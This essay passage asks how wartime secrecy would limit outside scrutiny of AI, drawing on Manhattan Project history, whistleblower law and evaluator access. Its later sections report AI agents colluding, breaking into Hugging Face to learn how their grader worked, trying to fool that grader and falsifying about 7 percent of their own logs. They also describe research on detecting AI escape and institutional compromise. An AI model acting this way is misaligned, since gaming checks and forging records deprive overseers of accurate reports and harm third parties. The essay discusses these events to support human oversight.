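In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked permission to publish the Franck Report. The Manhattan Project ordered eight changes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he had co-founded, printed the altered text in May, eleven months after he and his colleagues had finished the report. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions. Some cuts hid technical information, such as the government's interest in thorium. Others had no technical justification, including the removal of a passage on the need to choose carefully how the world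 would first learn of the bomb. The censors had inked and typed over one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could not read it until he examined an original copy in 2014. In it, the scientists apparently worried that an unannounced attack would lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein isn't certain of the word "nascent".

### Seventy names on a petition

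Leo Szilard, one of the seven, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade Roosevelt to start atomic research. That spring he had given a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman. In July Szilard tried again with a petition.

In the first version of his petition, Szilard called on Truman to rule out atomic bombs in that phase of the war. In the milder final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Even then, he wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the final version, although Szilard's letters give the number as 67. They included the physicist Eugene Wigner and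 an assistant director of the laboratory, but many were junior chemists and research assistants.

Szilard also sent copies to other sites. In the *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues they had a special responsibility because the public did not know about the choice. He pointed out that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for staying silent when protest could have cost them their lives. He thought the project's scientists risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge.

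He was too optimistic. On the same day, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, who had commissioned the study of Britain's bombers, to ask what Szilard had said at their 1943 meeting in Washington. Dannen (1995), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, explains that if Szilard had revealed a secret there, Groves could have had him charged under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had even refused to discuss a question that arose from work at Cherwell's own laboratory.

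Compartmentalization limited the number of signatures on the petition, because many workers did not know they were making a bomb and so could have no opinion about using one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) also describes how military authorities halted the petition at Oak Ridge, saying it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. They were right, since the opening lines said that the Army now had atomic bombs, and a lost copy would have given away the project's main secret. Some Oak Ridge staff raised the same security objection in a counter-petition, and also argued that soldiers in the Pacific were entitled to any weapon that could save even a handful of American lives.

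At Los Alamos, Edward Teller decided not to circulate the petition. He later said Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer, who passed it to Groves. It left Chicago on July 24, but Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on August 6. They might well have rejected it, but the official route let Groves, who wanted to stop the petition, decide when to forward it.

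### After Japan surrendered

The scientists were still restricted from speaking after the war ended. Nichols wrote to Szilard that the ceasefire had not changed the limits on releasing information "in any way" and that the Espionage Act still applied. He warned that loose talk and speculation endangered the nation's future and had to be controlled. A second copy, cataloged as Nichols's *Warning against loose talk and speculation jeopardizing the future of the nation*, names no recipient, so he probably sent the letter to many people.

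Szilard had already been trying to publish. On August 11 he told the Army's office in Chicago that he would consider himself free to release the petition in two days unless somebody pointed out a military secret in it. He then offered it to the journal *Science*. His draft gave the number of signers but not their names, because security rules forbade him to name them. On August 25 he had to telegraph the editors that he could not release the text.

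The Manhattan District wanted to reclassify the petition as secret, and told Szilard that publishing it would violate his employment contract with the University of Chicago. He complained to the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, that the District's definition of "secret" included information that might injure "the prestige of any governmental activity". Under that definition, officials could suppress almost any serious criticism of their work.

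Szilard accepted some secrecy. He had opposed publishing Smyth's official account of the project because he thought it released too much technical information. He told Hutchins that scientists might need to hold back while the government negotiated over international control, but that their restraint had to be voluntary. By June 1946 the War Department seems to have let the signers decide whether to publish. Even so, a 1963 newspaper article, Papers Past's *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, still presented his fight with Groves as news.

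It is hard to say how much signing harmed people. The government's file on the petition contains two undated lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date when someone left the project. Dannen infers that officials drew up the lists to retaliate. He may be right, but the lists don't show how anyone used them. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, partly because many could not get a security clearance and others no longer wanted to. Wigner became research director at Oak Ridge in 1946, so signing did not end every career.

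### The adviser who lost his clearance

Oppenheimer had sided with the government in 1945, and he gave his later advice in private, through a committee that Congress had set up to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee, which he chaired, advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman later ordered one.

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Nichols, by then its general manager, signed the charges. Most concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and had gone on discouraging work on it after Truman's decision. A three-member board held a secret hearing in the spring of 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed by four votes to one. Smyth, by then a commissioner, dissented.

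The government had a real case against Oppenheimer. He admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's suggestion that scientists pass information to the Soviet Union. The exposure of Klaus Fuchs in 1950 had shown how much damage one trusted physicist could do. The commission's majority said it based its decision on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, and that he had been entitled to his opinion about the hydrogen bomb.

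But the commission had cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, when it already knew about most of those associations, and the hearing board had called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. An adviser who read the charges could reasonably conclude that unpopular advice might end up in a security file. The commission soon published a redacted transcript, which Wellerstein's *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* (2015) puts at some 690,000 words. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary canceled the 1954 decision.

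### What the law lets an insider say

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to give information about national defense to someone who isn't entitled to it, if the giver has reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison. The law has no public-interest defense, so a defendant can't win an acquittal by showing that voters needed the information. At Daniel Ellsberg's trial in 1973, the judge stopped him from telling the jury why he had copied the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg went free only because the judge later dismissed the case over government misconduct.

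Contracts restrict insiders too, as Szilard discovered. Many people with access to secrets agree to submit their writing for official review before publishing. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book on Vietnam because he had skipped that review. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

Cleared employees have lawful ways to complain. People who work for the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send a credible complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress. Members of the armed forces can write to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and the law forbids their superiors from retaliating. They must still make sure that anyone who receives classified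 details is cleared to see them.

These channels are better suited to reporting crimes and obvious abuses than to reporting that AI systems are slipping from human direction. An "urgent concern" can be a serious problem or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. The captain's 29 seconds don't break any rule. She could call them a serious deficiency, but an inspector general could just as easily decide that she was disagreeing with her commander about staffing.

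### Who protects staff at AI companies?

Employees of AI companies have run into the same gap. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks the signers feared weren't illegal yet.

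California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly fills the gap. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, when they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

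California's SB 53 would do little for someone worried about military AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and an army that relies too heavily on software may be acting lawfully. The state also can't authorize anyone to disclose federal secrets.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and dangers to national security as well as public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5. Even if it passes, a ban on firing whistleblowers would not by itself protect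 them from prosecution for revealing classified information.

Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft from June that included whistleblower protections. Lawmakers later split the draft into eleven bills. One provision would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of one of those lawmakers, quoted in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Depending on the final wording, AI staff could gain national whistleblower protection or lose part of the protection California gave them.

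Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the accusation. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody outside the company can tell who is right, and the remaining staff may draw their own conclusions.

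### Eleven hundred signatures

Despite these risks, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on the pace of frontier AI development, in July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the same month one of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. Outsiders could learn of those intrusions from the companies involved, while the letter showed them that concern about the pace of development was common among the people doing the work.

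It is harder to dismiss 1,100 signers at competing companies than one person who may hold a grudge, but their number doesn't prove them right. Many may know little about safety or about military uses of their companies' products, and colleagues who disagreed had no reason to sign.

A single resignation can also get legislators' attention quickly. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) lists his departure among the causes of growing alarm as senators negotiated a bill on AI safety. Under one proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that companies were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Coxon helped draw attention to the bill, but it might never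 pass, because President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules.

If a wartime government classified frontier AI work, outsiders could lose most of this information. Employees would have to submit any open letter for review, and security officers might forbid them to publish their names, as they did with Szilard's signers. Compartmentalization would also make it harder for an engineer to learn that people at other companies shared her worries. She might conclude that she was alone and say nothing.

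### A supplier says no

Companies can object too, not just individuals. Anthropic's Claude models were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks when the company and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

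Anthropic argued that current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do with scattered personal data. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, and that existing law and its own policies already set the limits. It did not want to depend on a private supplier that might refuse permission in the middle of an operation. An elected government has a good claim to make military decisions without asking a software company. But the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, as it was about to do with Directive 3000.09, while changing a contract required Anthropic's agreement.

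Anthropic refused to give way. On February 27, the day before the bombing of Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to label it a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic went to court, which few employees have the money to do. It also had a commercial interest in its reputation for caution.

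A company that annoys the government also has to worry about its business. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public in June, until the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. Whatever the reason for the controls, other executives could see how much of a company's business the government can stop.

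Because the contract dispute was public, anyone could learn which limits the Pentagon wanted to remove, and legislators could ask why. Neither side revealed how officers were using Claude or how carefully they checked its output. If the contract's existence had been secret, outsiders would not have known there were limits to argue about.

### Are official channels enough?

Many officials would say that insiders should use the channels the law provides. An inspector general can examine the evidence without revealing it to an enemy, and can find out whether a worried employee has misunderstood something outside her own compartment. Public objection can do harm, for instance by showing an enemy that it could flood the queue with decoys. Sincere insiders can also do harm, as Klaus Fuchs did when he gave the atomic bomb's design to the Soviet Union, believing he was doing right.

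This is a good but not decisive argument against letting every employee decide which secrets to publish, because official channels often fail. In 2002 several former NSA employees and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general about waste in a surveillance program called Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, gave the investigators evidence. Their report, finished in late 2004, supported much of the complaint, but the government kept it secret. Drake later talked to a newspaper reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act with keeping classified documents at home. The next year they dropped those charges, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

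In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld it from Congress. The inspector general told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, so they knew what to demand, and Congress obtained it after weeks of public pressure.

A channel is therefore more useful if the people who run the program can't block it, as Groves was able to block Szilard's petition. The captain might have a right to speak directly to cleared staff on a defense committee, not only about broken rules but also about a change in how people supervise a system. She could tell them how far review times had fallen without naming a target, and suggest that they ask for the computer's logs.

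## What could outside researchers detect if AI work were classified?

A committee that asked for the computer's logs, as the captain suggested, would probably need outside experts to interpret them. Independent researchers would be the obvious people to ask, but they get most of what they know about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) from the companies that build it. They can pay to use a model and test it, and they can read its system card, in which the developer describes the model's capabilities and safety test results. A few groups can examine models before release. Otherwise, researchers rely on accident reports and on measurements that companies publish about their own work.

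Some state laws now require a little of this, with exceptions for national security, but companies provide most of it voluntarily. A government that classified frontier AI work during a war could stop all of it. An accident in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders would lose, because they could follow it almost from start to finish.

### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

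Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16, 2026, that someone had broken into part of its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, stole credentials, and spread to several groups of computers over a weekend. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human help, did all of this. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model the agents ran on. It reported the break-in to the police.

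The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a tool for installing software. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the grading worked.

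METR published these findings on August 26. OpenAI released its own report the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The public therefore had two detailed accounts within six weeks of the first announcement.

Classification could have broken this chain at every link. Hugging Face could announce the break-in because it was a private company with no duty of secrecy. A military contractor in the same position might have had to tell the Pentagon and nobody else. If the agents had been running on a network without internet access, they could not have reached Hugging Face and could have broken into only other computers in the same secret program.

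Even after the announcement, outsiders needed OpenAI to come forward to learn whose agents were involved. Hugging Face thought the intruder might be using either a commercial model or one anyone can download. If the people running a secret program recognized their own agents in the announcement, they could keep quiet, and they might have to, because coming forward would reveal that the program existed.

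OpenAI also decided what METR could investigate. It chose the dates and excluded its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and earlier incidents during training. The researchers had arranged to spend two days at its offices, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of one of the agents' joint projects, when it was actually an agent's name. Investigators who needed security clearances could wait months for their first visit, and an army might not invite them back.

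Under the agreement, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They stood by their findings but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of their drafting choices. Officials running a classified program could forbid investigators even to mention that something had been removed.

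The investigation also showed that logs can be unreliable. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained some faked entries, all of them small. An examiner who wanted to know how long the ten officers in the imaginary headquarters spent on each recommendation would therefore need a record that the targeting software could not alter.

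The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who found the agents' output often wrong or "really hard to understand". Investigators on a closed network might have worse AI tools, or none.

The Hugging Face case is close to the best outsiders can hope for, because it had a victim with its own evidence and happened on particular days. AI drift may have no such victim and no clear dates. Outsiders may also have missed other incidents like the Hugging Face one. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He has yet to prove that in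 court. If he is right, the case the public could follow closely was a small part of the total.

### A figure that only Anthropic had

A company's own measurements can reveal gradual change better than accident reports. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

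This may be the clearest public sign so far of work passing from people to AI in small steps. It doesn't show that people at Anthropic have stopped directing the research. The company wants to automate some of its work, and its staff may be checking the results carefully. To tell whether they are, an outsider would need figures like those for the imaginary headquarters, such as review time and the rejection rate. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' mistakes could have affected its figures.

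Outside researchers had no way other than the published index to learn that the share had risen at least 26-fold in six months. They might have noticed new models arriving faster, but that could also happen because a company had bought more chips or hired more people. A wartime government would have reason to keep such an index secret, because a rival could use it to estimate how soon the next generation of models would arrive. If nobody had ever published the index, it would have been a deep secret, meaning that outsiders would not have known it existed.

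### Twelve traces of an AI system out of control

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied whether outsiders, without a company's help, could use open-source intelligence (the analysis of publicly available information) to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, nuclear nonproliferation and human rights investigation, and promised them anonymity.

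The study uses two threat models, or descriptions of how the danger could arise. In the first, an AI agent escapes from where its developers put it and acquires resources for itself. In the second, called "institutional compromise", an AI system that an institution has deliberately installed starts to go beyond what its operators intended. Bollinger and colleagues recommend working on the second one first because it could happen with AI that already exists.

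Institutional compromise is also much closer to drift. The researchers concluded that as AI agents prove useful, people check them less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done, and "gradually transfer decision-making authority they never intended to give". To detect this, somebody would have to watch both what the system does and how the staff respond to it. The researchers found no technical framework that covers this.

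The researchers identified twelve traces and rated each on how feasible it would be to detect and how much it would reveal. Conversations with AI systems that users post online are among the most promising. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used them to document hundreds of incidents. The experts had the most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of those companies each time it uses the model.

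Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open-source detection is partly feasible and worth building now. They are too optimistic in claiming that outsiders could monitor the most promising signs without special access. A cloud company can see its own traffic, but an independent researcher generally can't, and they acknowledge elsewhere that many of the most revealing traces are private. Nobody has tested the methods on a confirmed loss of control, because the team knew of none when it published in June.

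They also found that outsiders can see less when an institution runs an AI agent on its own machines instead of in a commercial cloud. A closed military network, cut off from the public internet, would be an extreme case. The table below lists the study's feasibility ratings beside a judgment about what outsiders could still see on such a network. The study did not make that judgment, which is inferred from how closed networks work.

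| Trace | Feasibility in the study | On a closed military network (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that users post online | High | Lost: users may not post them |
| Far more work than a task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | Visible only if the system acts outside the network |
| Traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | Lost: the model runs inside the network |
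| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | Lost: outsiders see neither the explanations nor the actions |
| Unexpected connections, or copies of the system on other machines | Low; high with a regulator's access | Visible only if the system gets out |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings | High | Partly survives in unclassified budgets and contracts |
| Public code and leaked passwords | High | Lost, unless a contractor makes a mistake |
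| Databases of AI incidents | High | Partly survives for incidents with public victims |
| Suppliers' security and supply chains | Medium | Partly survives for known commercial suppliers |
| Technical habits that identify a group of agents | Medium | Visible only if the agents act outside the network |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Lost: outsiders can't see the records |
| Activity at a pace or length no person could manage | Medium | Visible only if it affects the outside world |

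If this judgment is right, three of the twelve traces would remain partly visible, all of which the study rates as medium in value. Outsiders would no longer see the five traces it rates most valuable, or would see them only if the system acted outside its network. Spending records would probably be the most useful remaining trace for someone looking for drift. A jump in spending on targeting software with no new reviewers, like a jump in strikes, would be a good reason to ask about review time.

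The people who run and use the closed network could still see most of these traces, so classification mainly changes who can look. Outsiders might also learn about a military model from its commercial version. If they found that the commercial version tended to falsify its logs, for example, they could warn the army without knowing how the army used the model.

### Could AI research be secret from birth?

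Ordinary US classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. A company's own research is therefore not classified unless the company does it for the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, however, information about how to design, make or use atomic weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

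In 1979, the government relied on the born-secret rule to stop *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources. Because the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, no higher court has decided whether the rule is compatible with freedom of the press.

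The rule probably already covers a bomb design that a private company's AI model produces, because the law defines the secret by its subject. It doesn't cover AI itself. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have trouble deciding what to make secret, since people all over the world use the same methods for translation, medicine and advertising. The government can also use narrower powers to write secrecy into contracts, restrict exports, and order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret.

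The effect on outside scrutiny would depend on the wording of the law. Companies could still publish something like Anthropic's index if the law covered only methods for training the most powerful models, but publishing it might be a crime if the law covered any information about what those models can do or how a developer uses them. The *Progressive* case would be a poor precedent for banning the index, because the judge was worried about helping another country build a hydrogen bomb, and a figure for how much research Claude leads can't be used to build a weapon.

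### A few dozen people in the room

Secrecy would also reduce the number of people who judge whether an AI system is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.

Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expects a company that built AGI to keep quiet for longer, because it would fear public anger, faster competition or a government order to stop. AI would be doing much of the research by then, so fewer employees would need to know. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system safe and checking whether it was. A similarly small group of executives and officials would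 decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

He also expects the company to bring in the president, partly because a president who already knew about the project would treat a later whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would then hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak. Kokotajlo thinks that under these conditions the group would most likely approve an unsafe system while believing it was safe. The most dangerous faults would be those that led the system to hide them.

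He gives rough odds for the possible outcomes, but they add up to 95 percent and include categories he never defines, so they are not much use as a forecast. His basic argument doesn't depend on the odds. When fewer people examine a system, and they all have similar jobs and bosses, they are more likely to miss something. At Oak Ridge, a single visitor from another laboratory saw a danger that the plant's own staff had missed.

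As a remedy, Kokotajlo proposes that companies be open about almost everything except their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Companies would publish what their internal systems could do, along with a "safety case" explaining why they thought those systems were safe. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access and let employees criticize the safety case in public without approval.

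One objection to giving outside researchers access is that it would make models easier to steal, since a spy could bribe or hack anyone who has access. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A thief with enough access could also collect a model's answers and use them to train an imitation without obtaining the weights. The risk of theft is a serious argument against giving ten thousand people access to a military model, but a much weaker one against publishing a safety case or a measurement of how much AI work people still check.

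Another objection to openness is that news of a breakthrough would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he now thinks that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that the Chinese government would find out anyway, just as Stalin learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. That comparison supports him only partly, because Germany and Japan did not find out. The Franck Report also warned that revealing the bomb would start a race in earnest. Whether openness speeds up rivals probably depends on how good their spies are and how much effort they are holding back, and outsiders know little about either.

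A third reply is that a secret project can have excellent experts of its own, as the Manhattan Project did. Its physicists worried that the first bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, did the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo uses the episode to show how much a small group can end up deciding, but it also shows that a small group can get the right answer. The physicists had well-tested laws of physics, though, and nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a large AI model will do after training. When experts can't settle a question by calculation, it is more useful to have many people trying different tests.

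Publicity also might not give the public much influence. A commenter on a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that power would end up with the developers or the president even if everyone knew about the project, because there is no good way to turn the wishes of all humanity into instructions for an AI. That may be true, but people who know about a problem can at least try to stop it.

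### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Companies have started to try a compromise in which outside experts see confidential work but publish only part of what they learn. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent experts, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the usual tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

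Anthropic gives some outside evaluators fairly generous access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company computers and can talk to staff much as colleagues would. They can't see customers' data or confidential legal advice, and usually can't see the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can demand cuts only in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

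Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs the company's approval before it publishes. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already had a joint business group with Anthropic, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to government examiners inside large banks, but those examiners answer to regulators with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

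OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks to examine how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behavior. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

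The restriction on internal models matters a great deal for drift because a company would probably delegate its own research to its unreleased models. Under these terms, Transluce could find that a new model had started to evade supervision, but only the board committee and OpenAI would learn the details.

OpenAI also limits what evaluators can learn from its staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messaging system. An employee might mention there, without thinking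 it important, that nobody on the team reads the AI's code anymore. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for this kind of evaluation yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it described as mishandling sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Mowshowitz welcomes the new program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

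### Reviewers with clearances

A wartime government could embed evaluators in a classified program too. They would need clearances, and officials could reject a critic without giving a reason and would review anything the evaluators wanted to publish. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of a serious incident to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A government could allow all of this inside a secure building, and the evaluators might then learn more than any outsider knows today.

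Outside researchers might find it harder to tell the public about a problem than to detect it. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the US government since 1960. In 1995 it studied whether the country needed to keep testing nuclear weapons. The full report was secret, but a short public summary concluded that the weapons in the stockpile were reliable without further tests, and President Clinton backed a complete test ban that month. Voters couldn't see the evidence for that conclusion, so they had to decide whether they trusted the scientists.

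Cleared evaluators of military AI could publish a similar summary. To report on drift, they might confirm that officers still had enough time to judge recommendations, without revealing how many officers there were. They should also be free to state what they had asked for and not received. Apollo Research has negotiated this kind of right at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency". If an army agreed to it, the public would at least know what kind of information was missing, and legislators could demand that information.

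### Proofs that give nothing else away

Outsiders may also be able to check a secret program without trusting a reviewer. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston described how arms inspectors could use the idea to confirm that a warhead was genuine without learning its design.

In this scheme, inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead they already trust and through the one they are checking. A set of detectors behind each warhead counts the neutrons that come through. The owner secretly preloads both sets with counts chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same final number. The inspectors see a flat, uninformative result if the second warhead matches, and irregular numbers if it doesn't. They choose which set goes behind which warhead, so the owner can't prepare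 a special set to disguise a fake.

The imaginary headquarters could do something similar with its logs. Every night its computer would calculate a short code from the day's log and send the code to a legislative committee. The code would reveal nothing about the log, but if anyone altered the log later, the two would no longer match. At the end of each quarter, the headquarters would produce a mathematical proof that its logs matched the codes and that average review time had been at least one minute. Researchers could check the proof without learning how many recommendations or officers there were.

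If average review time had fallen to 29 seconds, the headquarters could not produce a valid proof. An enemy would also notice the missing proof and might guess that the officers were overworked, but would learn less than from the logs.

Existing technology could produce proofs about simple records like these. Proving exactly what a large AI model has computed takes much more computation. But even a perfect proof would only be as reliable as the log. The targeting software might have changed an entry before the computer calculated that night's code, or an officer might have left a recommendation open on her screen while she answered the phone.

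A better measure would be the share of known mistakes in the queue that the officers catch. If a cleared examiner kept a separate list of those mistakes, the headquarters could prove that its officers had rejected at least nine out of ten. An officer who had stopped reading the recommendations would fail that test no matter how long she left them on her screen.

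## Would secrecy last long enough to matter?

An army that refused every one of these checks would probably still lose its secrets eventually, because people talk, wars end and archives open. If outsiders learned within a few months that officers had stopped checking an AI system's recommendations, they could press for more officers, and secrecy would have done little lasting harm. After ten years, the army might have nobody left who could do the work without the system.

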